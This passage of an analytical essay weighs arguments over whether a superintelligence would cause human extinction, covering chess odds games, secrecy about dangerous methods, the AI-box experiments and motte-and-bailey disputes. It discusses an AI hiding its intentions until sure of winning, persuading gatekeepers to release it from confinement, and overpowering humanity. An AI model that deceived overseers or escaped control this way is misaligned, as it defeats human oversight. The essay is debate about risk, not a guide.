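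Barnett also asked who the two players were. Chess has one player on each side, while a conflict over AI might involve many AIs and governments, some of them working together. titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that people can control might help them defeat a more intelligent one that they can't. The gap in ability between the hostile AI and people assisted by other AIs could be much smaller than the gap between the hostile AI and people alone. The gap would be largest if the AIs all sided with one another, as Karnofsky assumes in his argument about defeat.

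Barnett also asked whether the AI wants to win at all. It might not be an agent, or it might be one that doesn't want this sort of outcome. The question matters on Yudkowsky's own account, since he wrote that he can predict the result of Kasparov's game only because he knows what Kasparov is trying to do. Similarly, a passenger who trusts the driver's skill but doesn't know the destination can't predict that the car will reach the airport.

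Proponents generally say that nobody knows what a superintelligence would want, so they can't predict extinction in quite the way Yudkowsky predicted Kasparov's victory. They rely instead on the idea that many goals require the same intermediate steps. Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine that we might recognise as efficiently collecting and distributing energy without knowing what the energy was for. Similarly, a passenger who doesn't know the destination can still predict that the driver will stop for fuel on a long journey.

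The forecast of extinction has two parts: the AI will achieve its goal, and people will not survive as a result. Chess supports only the first part. When we predict that Stockfish will win, we are predicting that it will achieve its goal, whereas in most versions of the extinction argument people die as a consequence of the AI pursuing some other goal.

Barnett's remaining question was what "winning" means. An AI might win by ending up with more resources than people have or by killing everyone, which are very different outcomes for the losers. A chess player wins by trapping the opponent's king, often with many of the loser's other pieces still on the board. Extinction is more like capturing every piece. A beginner can be almost certain of losing to Stockfish without being at all certain of losing every pawn, and the Elo formula gives no probability of losing them all.

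These questions don't refute the chess comparison, and proponents have an answer to each. But the answers are claims about AI, its goals and its rivals, and they need their own evidence. Someone who accepts them all can use chess to explain why the AI's exact plan is hard to foresee, but chess gives no reason to accept them.

### Playing without a queen

Chess can at least show what happens when players start with unequal forces, because in a game at odds the stronger player begins with a piece missing. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur facing a grandmaster, and argued that there was no point in going into the details of such a fight. titotal replied that an amateur with an extra queen can beat even the chess engine Stockfish.

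titotal tested this by removing pieces from Stockfish 14's side. With the queen gone, titotal lost only one game in ten, mainly by avoiding terrible mistakes and exchanging pieces at every opportunity. Each exchange made the extra queen count for more and left Stockfish with fewer ways to set traps. With two bishops missing, the results were about even over four games. But with only a rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games before managing a draw, and needed about another 30 to get a win.

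titotal concluded that some disadvantages are too large for any intelligence to overcome. This is obviously true in chess, since nobody could win with a lone king, and it answers the claim that the details of a conflict never matter. But a queen is no longer enough for most amateurs. Stockfish wasn't designed for games at odds. Several people, working independently of the regular project behind another program, Leela Chess Zero, have since built versions of Leela that are.

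In November 2025, 19 strong players met in Jerusalem to play the chess program Leela, with an hour and a half each plus thirty seconds a move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela started 31 of the games without a rook and won 18 of them, drew eight and lost five. People had assumed for decades that an extra rook was enough for a master to beat a program in a slow game. Leela played at blitz speed on a home computer, in up to twelve games at once. Every player who beat it at rook odds scored at least 97% on the website's measure of accuracy, and some players lost with 90% or more.

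The best players in the world do badly against Leela in fast games. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the grandmaster Larry Kaufman reports that Hikaru Nakamura lost a blitz match 14–2 when Leela started without a knight, and then lost again, 9.5 to 4.5, when it started without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge that offered other masters a larger handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponent gave up only a knight. Several grandmasters tried, and only one, Jeffery Xiong, finished ahead.

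| Leela or Stockfish starts without | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A queen (Stockfish 14) | titotal, rating about 1,100 | titotal won about 90% of games |
| A rook (Stockfish 14) | titotal | titotal won about 2% of games |
| A rook (Leela) | Jerusalem players, average rating 2,166, slow games | Leela won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| A rook (Leela) | Nakamura, blitz | Leela won 7, drew 5, lost 2 |
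| A queen, against an opponent without a knight (Leela) | Xiong, blitz | Xiong won the match 20–14 |

These results support the proponents' case more than titotal's games did. Experienced players had badly underestimated how much a skilled opponent could do from a position that looked lost, and people might make the same mistake about an AI with no army. An advantage is also worth less to someone who can't use it. In a passage that titotal quotes, Kaufman estimates that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to an international master, the rank below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old.

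But critics can also use these games, because the results depended heavily on how much time the players had. Without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in blitz games against elite grandmasters, but only 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. An AI that thinks far faster than people might in effect force them to play blitz. If it had to wait months for experiments or factories, people would have time to think too.

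Greater skill at ordinary chess also didn't automatically make the programs better at winning from behind. *Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on how such programs choose their moves, reports that letting earlier versions of Leela examine more positions improved their play at odds only up to a point, about 800 positions when they had no queen. Beyond that, they began to play like the strongest ordinary programs, which are worse at odds chess. A new search method gained about 150 rating points against people online. The Leela programs had also played more than a million games at odds by December 2025, so their developers had many chances to adjust them. A superintelligence might practise in simulations, but it couldn't attempt a million real takeovers and learn from the failures.

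The length of a conflict matters too. *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent*, an essay that models competition on the video game Dota 2, argues that an AI wouldn't need extraordinary powers to win if its decisions were slightly but consistently better. It supposes that every 1,500 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by three, so a very large gap of 12,000 points gives odds of 6,561 to one. Small advantages can also add up. If a struggle consists of 1,000 separate, equally important contests and the AI has a 52% chance of winning each, it has about an 89% chance of winning more than half. If people start with a lead of 100 contests, the AI's chance of overtaking them falls to about 3%. But if the struggle lasts for 10,000 contests, the AI's chance of overcoming the same lead is above 99%.

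This is an invented example, and real struggles don't consist of equal and independent contests. One decisive event, such as people shutting down the AI's computers in the first week, could end the struggle before a small advantage had time to add up. titotal similarly notes that an AI discovered early might face all the world's armed forces while it still depended on people for electricity. But titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal, which chess lacks, would all favour the more intelligent side. A commenter added that a superintelligence wouldn't let people discover the conflict until it was sure of winning. Nobody knows whether humanity's advantage in a real conflict would be as small as a pawn or as large as two queens.

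### Endpoints and paths

Yudkowsky also makes the broader claim that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. Barnett thought this sounded like an excuse, because forecasts usually get worse the further ahead they go. In the discussion that followed, other people offered examples from science in which the endpoint is easier to predict.

One example was that scientists can say something useful about the climate in 2100 although nobody can forecast the weather two months ahead. Barnett answered that this compares an average with a single day, and that the right comparison is between the climate in 2100 and in 2040. Another critic pointed out that a climate forecast depends on detailed assumptions about the years in between, such as how much carbon people emit.

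Chemical reactions are a better example for Yudkowsky's side. Chemists can often predict the stable mixture a reaction will end in, although the short-lived substances that form along the way are hard even to observe. Barnett accepted this, but replied that chemists have strong theoretical and experimental reasons to expect a particular equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that the world must settle into one particular state after people build advanced AI, and proponents would also have to show that this state had no humans in it.

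Radioactive decay is the clearest case of an endpoint that is far more certain than its timing. Nobody can say when an atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it will last an hour is less than one in a quintillion. But the same theory also predicts what happens in between. Of a thousand such atoms, about 500 should be left after one minute and about 250 after two. If 900 were left after two minutes, nobody would still trust the forecast for the end of the hour.

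One commenter argued that the theory behind a forecast usually lets a forecaster predict some of what will happen before the outcome, though not all of it. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth may not know its colour, but can say where people will see it in the sky before it arrives. Someone who correctly predicted that Covid would infect millions within five months also had an idea of how many people it would infect in two.

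It is fair to ask for predictions besides the final outcome, and the chess example provides some. Someone who is sure that the chess program Stockfish will win today also expects it to win tomorrow, to beat the neighbours, and to reach positions that a stronger program would rate as increasingly good for Stockfish. They can expect all this without predicting a particular move. Likewise, a passenger on the way to the airport can expect the remaining distance to shrink over most of the journey.

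There are exceptions. Another participant said that people as early as Leonardo da Vinci guessed that humans would fly because birds did, long before anyone had a design that worked. They were right without knowing the details, but they guessed only that flight was possible and gave no date or probability. Barnett didn't dispute that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous. He objected to putting the chance of doom this century above 80% unless the world paused AI development. Someone else suggested that the predictable warning signs might come too late to act on. That could well be true of an AI that hides its plans, but explaining why evidence might be missing doesn't replace the evidence.

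### When the method can stay unknown

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* saw nothing strange in predicting results without predicting actions. Anyone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The thermostat responds to whatever happens. Kasparov likewise responds to whatever his opponent plays, and we know that he can because we have seen him win.

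But we can predict that a thermostat will keep a room at 20°C, without knowing when the heating will switch on, only if we know the heater is powerful enough for the room and the weather. Similarly, predicting that a superintelligence would cause extinction, without knowing how, depends on the some-route claim, that at least one route is available to it. Stockfish's victory is predictable from an ordinary starting position because it can reach winning positions from there, but no amount of skill would let it win with a lone king. The chess argument can therefore explain why a proponent doesn't know which route an AI would take, but it assumes that a route exists.

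Proponents can reasonably forecast extinction without knowing the method if they have good reason to believe three things about the AI. It must be steering towards an outcome that kills everyone, or towards goals that would nearly all have that effect. It must be able to change its plans when people get in its way. Its advantage must outweigh whatever people start with, including control of the power stations and time to respond. These beliefs also need support from something other than the forecast itself, just as Kasparov's earlier games support his reputation.

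If all of this holds, ruling out nanotechnology barely weakens the forecast, just as one closed road barely changes a driver's chance of reaching the airport. But if the AI may be pursuing a different outcome, or if no method of causing extinction would work, its skill at choosing methods doesn't make extinction any more likely.

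## Silence justified by danger

Some proponents say that no human could foresee the AI's method, as in the chess comparison, while others might claim to know one that is too dangerous to publish. Critics often treat both as the same refusal to answer. But someone who claims to know a method is claiming that it already exists, so another person could in principle examine it.

### How often anyone claims to know

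Public claims to know a secret method appear to be much rarer than claims that the method can't be foreseen, though nobody seems to have counted. At TED, Yudkowsky said he couldn't predict how the conflict would go, and he and Soares write much the same on their book's website. One of the few clear claims to a secret method is a comment in an online discussion about why arguments for AI risk contain so little detail. The commenter had thought of a few very specific world-ending scenarios that seemed quite plausible, but had hesitated to share them for fear that someone would carry them out.

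Proponents don't usually keep the general routes secret. *Hundred ways a superintelligence could kill you (non-serious exercise)* (2026), a list its author wrote in one sitting for fun, begins with the weapons most people would think of first. A careful writer would withhold the working details, but even Michael Nielsen, who thinks vagueness is worth preserving, doesn't claim to have any. In a talk, *ASI existential risk* (2025), he uses "recipe for ruin" to mean a cheap, easily made technology that could end humanity, and says that fortunately we don't yet know of one.

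A better-documented case comes from nuclear weapons. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, the leading American designer of such weapons, mentioned a possible bomb design to the writer John McPhee but called it "so simple that I just don't want to describe it". Taylor's career gave listeners reason to believe him. McPhee printed the remark in a book, and it prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built one, perhaps because the nuclear material is hard to get.

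Taylor revealed information just by saying that a simple method existed, because other people then knew it was worth looking for. Someone with a dangerous method might therefore not mention it at all. Public statements are a poor guide to how many such people there are, but that is no reason to assume there are many.

### The AI-box experiments

As early as 2002, Yudkowsky asked people to accept a result without seeing the evidence. Some people he argued with thought a superintelligence would be harmless if its makers sealed it in a computer and only exchanged text with it. He thought it would persuade its makers to let it out. When the people he argued with said they couldn't imagine being persuaded, he offered to play the AI himself.

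Yudkowsky, playing an AI confined to a box, talked with a "gatekeeper" in a private text channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could refuse to release him for any reason or none, and Yudkowsky would pay if he was still in the box at the end. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March 2002 and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and both let him out. The players had agreed to reveal only the outcome, and Yudkowsky has never explained how he won, except to say later that he used no special trick and "just did it the hard way".

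He kept the conversations secret to stop people from reading them and deciding that the same words wouldn't have worked on them, not because the conversations were dangerous. He had a point, since someone reading a transcript at leisure isn't under the pressure the gatekeeper faced. But secrecy also shuts out readers who might find real faults. In a later forum argument, a critic noted that the gatekeeper had to stay and engage for the agreed time. The person playing the AI could win by being so unpleasant that the gatekeeper wanted to leave, or by making arguments too long to assess without help. A real gatekeeper could walk away or ask a colleague. Without a transcript, critics can only guess at faults, and nobody can check their guesses.

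The outcomes are better supported. Yudkowsky recommended that players announce each test publicly beforehand, and that a gatekeeper who released the AI confirm it in a message, digitally signed if possible. The gatekeepers had started out as sceptics, so he would have needed their help to fake a win. Hal Finney, a reader, suggested letting outsiders question the gatekeeper in public first, to show how firmly the person meant to refuse.

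Yudkowsky later played three more games after people offered him stakes of thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two. The losses make the feat less impressive, but his reporting them himself makes his account more believable. He called the results of the original tests "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems about right. They suggest that a clever person can sometimes change a confident sceptic's mind, and an AI more persuasive than any human should do better. They don't show whether it could kill everyone once it was out.

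### The bind between vagueness and danger

Critics call the extinction claim untestable if its proponents stay vague, but if proponents describe a particular route, critics such as titotal rebut it in detail. An account complete enough to withstand that criticism might also serve as instructions for carrying it out.

In the 2023 notes, Nielsen uses an imaginary antimatter bomb to illustrate how danger can justify silence. Verifiable instructions for making one cheaply would be a far more compelling argument than the suggestion that an AI might discover such instructions, but anyone could then follow them. Nielsen compares the proponent to an employee whose boss asks them to make the case for their own firing, and who therefore has good reason to make it badly.

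Nielsen's 2025 talk gives an example of how much a writer can safely say about a method. Nielsen imagines a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for a pandemic virus, then answers a sceptic's objections. When the sceptic asks whether such a virus is possible, Nielsen concedes that nobody knows for sure, but argues from existing viruses that there is a considerable chance. A virologist who wanted more evidence would be asking for details that nobody should publish. Nielsen says the scenario isn't intended to convince anyone, and attributes much of the disagreement to how much proof people require. Some want direct, concrete proof of catastrophe, while others, including Nielsen, are prepared to act on simplified models and suggestive arguments.

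Proponents could still have a method checked without publishing it, by letting a few biologists and engineers examine it in private and publishing only the verdict. Sometimes a general warning is enough. Nielsen describes one about mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Scientists who had been working towards making them joined others in explaining in the journal Science why they might cause a mass extinction. Those scientists also publicly abandoned the work, which was a sign that they meant the warning. Other biologists could assess their reasons without a recipe.

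Silence can also do harm. Nielsen points out that a strong argument for the danger would probably lead people to avert it. The commenter with the secret scenarios shared this worry and asked when the benefit of convincing people would outweigh the risk of revealing the scenarios.

Danger also justifies withholding some methods more than others. Publishing a method is most dangerous if people could carry it out themselves, perhaps with help from a weaker AI. If it requires abilities that only a superintelligence has, a terrorist can't use it, and a superintelligence could presumably work it out unaided. Proponents therefore have the best reason for silence when their method would be a threat even if nobody built a superintelligence.

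Nielsen adds that these obstacles to making a strong case exist whether the worries about AI are well founded or "total baloney". A responsible proponent would leave out the dangerous details in either case, so the omission doesn't show whether proponents have a strong case.

### What a listener may infer

When someone says "I know but will not say", the statement is evidence of a method only so far as the speaker would be less likely to make it without one. Bayes' rule can be written in terms of odds:

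odds afterwards = odds before × P(says so | has a working method) ÷ P(says so | has none)

Suppose a listener initially thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the speaker has a working method. If 60% of people with such a method would say they had one, and 30% of people without one would too, the odds double to 2 to 9, or about 18%. If people without a method were just as likely to say it, the listener should stay at 10%. If only 3% of them would, the listener's estimate should rise to about 69%.

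Someone who claims to know a method but has none that works may be bluffing, or may sincerely believe in one that would fail. Yudkowsky seems to have been sincere about "diamondoid bacteria", and titotal could investigate the practical obstacles only because Yudkowsky had published the idea. If Yudkowsky had kept it secret as too dangerous, he might still be citing it as a method he knew.

Claiming to have a secret is easy, ends awkward questions and can make the speaker look clever and responsible. A specialist whose colleagues might later see the method has more to lose by exaggerating, which is one reason to take a bomb designer's hint more seriously than an unknown commenter's.

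The speaker's record of judging dangerous ideas also matters. In 2010 a LessWrong user described a thought experiment, now known as Roko's basilisk, in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky considered it a potential information hazard and banned discussion of it on the site for five years. Critics have since attacked its reasoning, and reports that it caused panic among readers now look exaggerated. The episode suggests that an idea can seem too dangerous to discuss even when it is unsound, but it is only weak evidence of how Yudkowsky would judge a method of killing, because the thought experiment didn't describe one.

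An independent check can be much stronger evidence than the speaker's word. Suppose an expert who examines the method in private would approve 90% of working methods and 10% of faulty ones. The expert's approval multiplies the odds that the method works by nine, from 2:9 to 2:1, so the listener who had reached 18% should now be at about 67%. This assumes that the expert tests the reasoning rather than trusting the speaker. A speaker who could easily arrange such a check but never does gives listeners a reason to lower their estimate.

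If the listener concludes that the speaker is bluffing, the some-route claim loses only the support that this speaker gave it.

### The cryptography secret of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI named no algorithms and said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They had told the US government, which on 2 December urged the operators of its most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses didn't affect the new US standards and were no immediate threat to the public.

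The companies asked to be believed without showing their evidence, but outsiders did not have to rely on their word alone. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Martin (2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use, which he declined to name. His agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, so the confirmation was not wholly independent. But the agency has its own expertise and would be embarrassed if it had vouched for a mistake.

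The companies' conduct also fits their explanation. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, and Anthropic published both. It kept quiet about the later weaknesses, which do affect deployed cryptography. Both companies are also bringing forward the move of their own systems to the new standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just to support a bluff.

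Experts can check a secret like this because the discoverers can give them a piece of mathematics or a program. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that a full attack such as the one on HAWK is extremely easy to verify. Anyone who has the code can run it and see whether it recovers keys and signs messages of their choosing. The discoverers could even keep the code secret and sign a message picked by a reviewer. Such a test harms nobody, but a method for killing everyone could not be fully tested without killing everyone.

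Some results in cryptography are harder to check. The attack on AES was a subtler speed-up, and even with a computer-checked proof, human experts may have to confirm that the theorem proved is the intended one. The December weaknesses might also be hard to check. But qualified people can still examine the argument in private, and everyone else can examine it if the companies publish it once the vulnerable systems have been replaced.

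Until then, the public has to rely on a few people. Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that those who know the details are, as far as Soghoian understands, sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access if they spoke. Their silence therefore can't be taken as agreement. Many cryptographers also distrust the National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that has supplied most of the technical information. NIST, the agency responsible for civilian standards, said it was still confident in its post-quantum standards, but appeared to be referring to lattice research that Anthropic had already published.

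Outsiders tried to guess the secret, as they had after Taylor's remark. Soghoian reports that one cryptography engineer studied which algorithms the NSA flagged in its guidance, and inferred that the secret might be a way to attack a widely used type of elliptic-curve cryptography without a quantum computer. Zvi (2026) reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that some people were saying encryption had been "cracked", which is untrue as far as anyone outside knows.

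Zvi traces much of the early talk to a misreading of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had said that AI labs were almost certainly withholding major discoveries, and he predicted that some of the algorithms would break cryptography in use. People took this prediction as a report of a particular break. Critics of the extinction argument make a similar mistake when they treat someone who expects an AI to find a method of killing as if that person were hiding one.

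Aaronson's forecast also shows that someone can sensibly expect a discovery without knowing what it will be. A reviewer could not have checked the December weaknesses before anyone found them, although Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses had always been there in the mathematics. A route to extinction could likewise exist before anyone finds it. But cryptographers can base such a forecast on their record of breaking many schemes that once looked secure, and there is no comparable record of anyone finding ways to kill all humans.

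A proponent can't cite secrecy as the reason for not describing a method that a future superintelligence would discover, because nobody has that method yet. Even a panel of experts with every security clearance would have nothing to examine. The proponent may still have good reasons to expect such a method to exist.

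## The motte-and-bailey accusation

Some critics accuse proponents of the extinction argument of using a motte-and-bailey, which means answering doubts about a bold claim with a modest one and then going back to the bold one. The name comes from a type of medieval castle. In *The vacuity of postmodernist methodology* (2005), the philosopher Nicholas Shackel describes a stone tower on a mound (the motte), surrounded by desirable land (the bailey) with a ditch around the land. The tower is dark and dank, so nobody lives there by choice. When there are too many attackers to hold off at the ditch, the defenders retreat to the tower until the attackers give up, and then move back onto the land.

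In an argument, the bailey is a position someone wants to hold but can't defend well, and the motte is one that is easy to defend but less attractive. Shackel was writing about postmodernists, but in a later post on the Practical Ethics blog he gives the example of someone who says morality is socially constructed. This sounds like a radical claim about right and wrong, until the speaker explains that "morality" only means people's beliefs about right and wrong, which they obviously get partly from other people.

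The philosophy paper *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* connects Shackel's idea to pseudoscience. It argues that a skilled pseudoscientist switches between versions of a theory and may even accuse critics of misrepresenting it. This can protect even a testable claim, because critics who bring evidence against the bold version end up arguing about the modest one. The fault is in how the person argues, whereas the some-route claim is hard to refute because of its logical form, even when people defend it honestly.

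Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014), which helped to popularise the term, already included an example about AI. Some people were certain that a "singularity" was coming, and defended this by defining the word as a time when technology is too different to imagine. Few would deny that such a time might come. But otherwise they used the word to mean an intelligence explosion, which takes much more evidence to predict.

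### Three pairs of claims

Critics accuse proponents of the extinction argument of moving between the claims in each row of this table.

| Modest claim | Bold claim | What the bold claim adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI could be dangerous | AI will probably kill everyone | A high probability |
| Humanity loses control | Everyone dies | A reason to expect no survivors |
| Some route to extinction exists | This particular route would work | An engineering claim that experts can check |

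The accusation about danger and probability appears in the discussion under *AI Doomerism in 1879*, which David Gross posted in May 2025. The commenter who made it is very probably Matthew Barnett, since other participants call him Matthew and Barnett has complained elsewhere on the same site about vague terms in AI safety, including "superintelligence" and "schemer". He argued that if George Eliot could anticipate the case for doom, it can't depend much on the details of modern AI. Someone replied that they already found it compelling to argue simply that building minds vastly smarter than our own seems dangerous, and that no technical fact about current systems had done more to change their view of humanity's chances.

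Barnett, if the attribution is correct, called this a motte-and-bailey. He accepted that AI could be dangerous, but said that aliens and large-scale human cloning could be too. He disputed the claim that doom is more likely than not.

The commenter was right that the bold and modest claims are different, but he didn't show that anyone had switched between them. The person he was answering said that further arguments justified more confident concern, which supports the bold claim rather than retreating from it. Another participant openly defended the modest claim and rejected the bold one. That person thought that arguments available in the nineteenth century could justify a risk estimate above 5%, but not above 50%. The commenter later quoted the announcement of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which shows that they state the bold claim without hedging, but not that they abandon it under pressure.

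*Levels of Doom*, another forum post, describes a similar shift between two meanings of "doom": human extinction and humanity permanently losing control of its future. Existential risk includes both, so someone who is worried about extinction may present an argument about existential risk, which may be much stronger than any argument that everyone would die. The post makes a matching accusation against people who want superintelligence for its own sake but talk about the abundance it would bring.

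Anyone can avoid this problem by giving separate estimates. In *The title is reasonable*, a defence of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Raemon (2025) puts the chance that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence at about 60%, and the chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe at about 80%. If a critic showed that an AI would probably keep some people alive, that would be a reason to lower the first estimate but not necessarily the second.

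The motte-and-bailey accusation about methods of killing came up in the nanotechnology dispute, when several people answered titotal's criticism of "diamondoid bacteria" by saying that an AI needs only some way to kill everyone. The claim that such a way exists is a poor motte, because it is hard to refute but not easy to defend. It is safer to claim that nobody can rule out such a way, but a proponent who retreats to that claim has no argument left that extinction is likely.

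### What a fair accusation must show

Suppose a speaker tells an audience that superintelligence has a 95% chance of killing everyone. A critic asks what supports the 95%, and the speaker answers that nobody can be sure we would survive. A week later the speaker repeats the 95% to another audience, with no new argument.

That is a motte-and-bailey, because the same speaker made both claims, used the modest one to defend the bold one, and then returned to the bold one without answering the objection. A critic who makes the accusation should be able to point to each of these steps. If the speaker never goes back to 95%, they may have changed their mind, and if they go back with a good new argument, the critic should answer it.

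If one researcher puts the chance of extinction from AI at 95% and another puts it at 10%, that isn't enough to establish a motte-and-bailey. The two disagree, and the second isn't retreating from 95%, because they never claimed it.

Shackel would allow a broader accusation. In the Practical Ethics post, he points out that a motte-and-bailey doctrine is a body of claims and not a single argument, so critics can object when some followers advance the bold claims while others give them cover by defending the modest ones. This seems reasonable for people who share a doctrine, such as colleagues who endorse the same book, but it is much harder to apply to everyone who worries about AI. Barnett and colleagues themselves say that no single text unifies the AI safety community. Someone who publicly rejects the bold claim also isn't giving it cover. Under Raemon's post, for example, the researcher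 Neel Nanda wrote that a risk above 20% was highly defensible and enough to support many of the book's conclusions, but that a risk above 98% was unreasonable.

### The title of the book

The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes an unqualified claim. In the introduction, Yudkowsky and Soares limit the claim to superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, and add, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review* quotes the passage as an example of the absolute statements its reviewer found off-putting.

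The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says the title "isn't intended to communicate complete certitude". Its page *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* compares the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. A brilliant doctor might still save the friend, perhaps leaving them paralysed, but nobody would call the warning dishonest.

This clarifies the bold claim without retreating from it. Yudkowsky and Soares begin the same answer by calling it overwhelmingly more likely that AI kills everyone, and they add that our loved ones will very probably die unless governments intervene. They no longer claim certainty, but they still claim near-certainty, which critics also objected to. The comparison with poison doesn't support near-certainty, because people know from experience that poison kills.

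Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a better accusation, about the book's conditions, in the comments on Raemon's post. Raemon had argued that many people who reject the title don't disagree with what the book says. For example, someone who expects researchers to understand AI far better before anyone builds superintelligence isn't contradicting a claim about present understanding. Greenblatt called this a motte-and-bailey, where the motte was that everyone would die if people built superintelligence directly, by scaling up current methods without understanding them better, and the bailey was that everyone will die on the current trajectory, barring a miracle or a long pause.

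The difference matters because Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to do an enormous amount of research before superintelligence arrives. If those AIs were well aligned, they might work out how to align their successors, in which case the narrow claim could be true even though the broad one was false. Raemon admitted that his phrasing had been "kinda motte-and-bailey-ish" and agreed that people could reasonably disagree about how different the techniques would have to be. But he thought the book clearly set a high bar that ordinary progress in understanding AI wouldn't meet.

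Raemon used the narrow claim to defend the title, but he conceded the point when challenged. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't make the switch themselves. Greenblatt thought they had meant the broad claim all along, and 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) also describes the book as being about the current trajectory. When the Clearer Thinking podcast asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill us all, he attached the same conditions as the book. But "anything remotely like current techniques" is vague enough to let the book's defenders move between the two claims without noticing.

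### Two defences from MIRI

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone or take the world out of human hands, and complained that the book didn't justify near-certainty. In *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, Harms (2026), an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the book argues that everyone would die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it. He attributed his own pessimism to years of failing to find solutions, and thought that nobody should become extremely confident after reading one short book. In the discussion that followed, a defender of the book said it was meant to make people take the risk seriously, and a commenter asked why, in that case, it had such a title.

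Harms didn't abandon the bold claim, and a person can firmly believe something while admitting that a short book won't prove it to others. But he concedes much of the blogger's complaint, because his reply means that most of the grounds for near-certainty are outside the book. If MIRI's staff then cited the book as sufficient proof of near-certainty, they would be going back to the bailey.

A closer case is *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, responded to the philosopher William MacAskill's criticism of the book on Twitter. Bensinger listed several things that he thought had to go right for MacAskill's optimism to be justified. He doubted that anyone could be more than 90% confident in all of them together, which left at least a 10% chance of ruin. He added that people wouldn't let their families board a plane with a one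 in ten chance of crashing.

MacAskill answered that a 10% chance of ruin was not what the book argued for, or what he had argued against. He called the risk of an AI takeover high but not extremely high, and gave 1% to 40% as an example. Bensinger's figure was within that range. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, made a similar point. He agreed that weaker claims were enough for the most important decisions, but said the book emphasised a much stronger claim, so MacAskill could reasonably respond to that.

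Bensinger does seem to hold both claims, since he says in the same reply that people would probably die even if AI improved gradually. But he used the 10% to argue against racing to build superintelligence, and a 10% chance of ruin is a good reason not to race. It would have been a motte-and-bailey if he had treated MacAskill's acceptance of a 10% risk as support for the book's near-certainty. MacAskill was still right that the 10% didn't defend the book, and a 10% risk also doesn't show that only a global ban would help.

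### The same accusation against critics

Slate Star Codex describes weak-manning as the opposite of a motte-and-bailey, and credits the comparison to a friend, probably Bensinger. People using a motte-and-bailey replace their own position with one that is easier to defend, whereas people who weak-man replace an opponent's position with a version that is easier to attack, which somebody really holds but which isn't the best case.

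A critic makes a mistake by rebutting one vivid scenario and then claiming that AI can't cause extinction. titotal avoided this mistake when criticising the nanotechnology example, and so did Kraus when criticising the Sable story.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is less careful. The review opens with the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares offer thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of the extraordinary evidence they need. If that is right, they haven't proved that AI will kill everyone, but the headline says that it won't. The review also says they believe AI research will inevitably produce superintelligence, when their claim is only about what happens if someone builds it. Headlines, like book titles, leave out qualifications, so it would be unfair to excuse one and condemn the other. A critic who defends "AI won't kill you" by saying that nobody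 has proved it will is making the same kind of switch as a proponent who defends the opposite claim in the same way.

*Levels of Doom* adds that objections to the extinction claim tend to miss the point if they don't address the case for humanity losing control. That is fair when someone has argued that losing control would be nearly as bad as extinction, but less fair when a proponent uses a title about death. Critics are entitled to answer the extinction claim alone, provided they don't say they have also answered the claim about losing control.

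Proponents can misread critics in the same way. Bensinger thought MacAskill was more or less telling governments to let companies race to build superintelligence. MacAskill replied that he did not believe this and wanted society to have the option of slowing AI down. Shlegeris thought this was a common mistake at MIRI, where people hear "this argument for disaster has a hole in it" as "disaster is impossible". Bensinger accepted that he had been overconfident about MacAskill's views, but still considered the review misleading.

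## What observations would count for or against the claim

People can state a claim carefully without making clear what would change their minds. Matthew Barnett made this complaint about MIRI in 2024. Several people there thought doom this century very likely, while he put the chance below 20%. He argued that anyone whose worldview supports such a sweeping claim should be able to use it to predict something new that others can check before doom. As far as he knew, none of MIRI's major predictions in twenty years had passed such a check.

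One reply was that MIRI's view must have been testable, because its researchers had grown more pessimistic. If something they observed made them more pessimistic, the opposite observation should have made them less so. Others answered that people also change their minds by thinking, as a mathematician can learn a theorem without observing anything.

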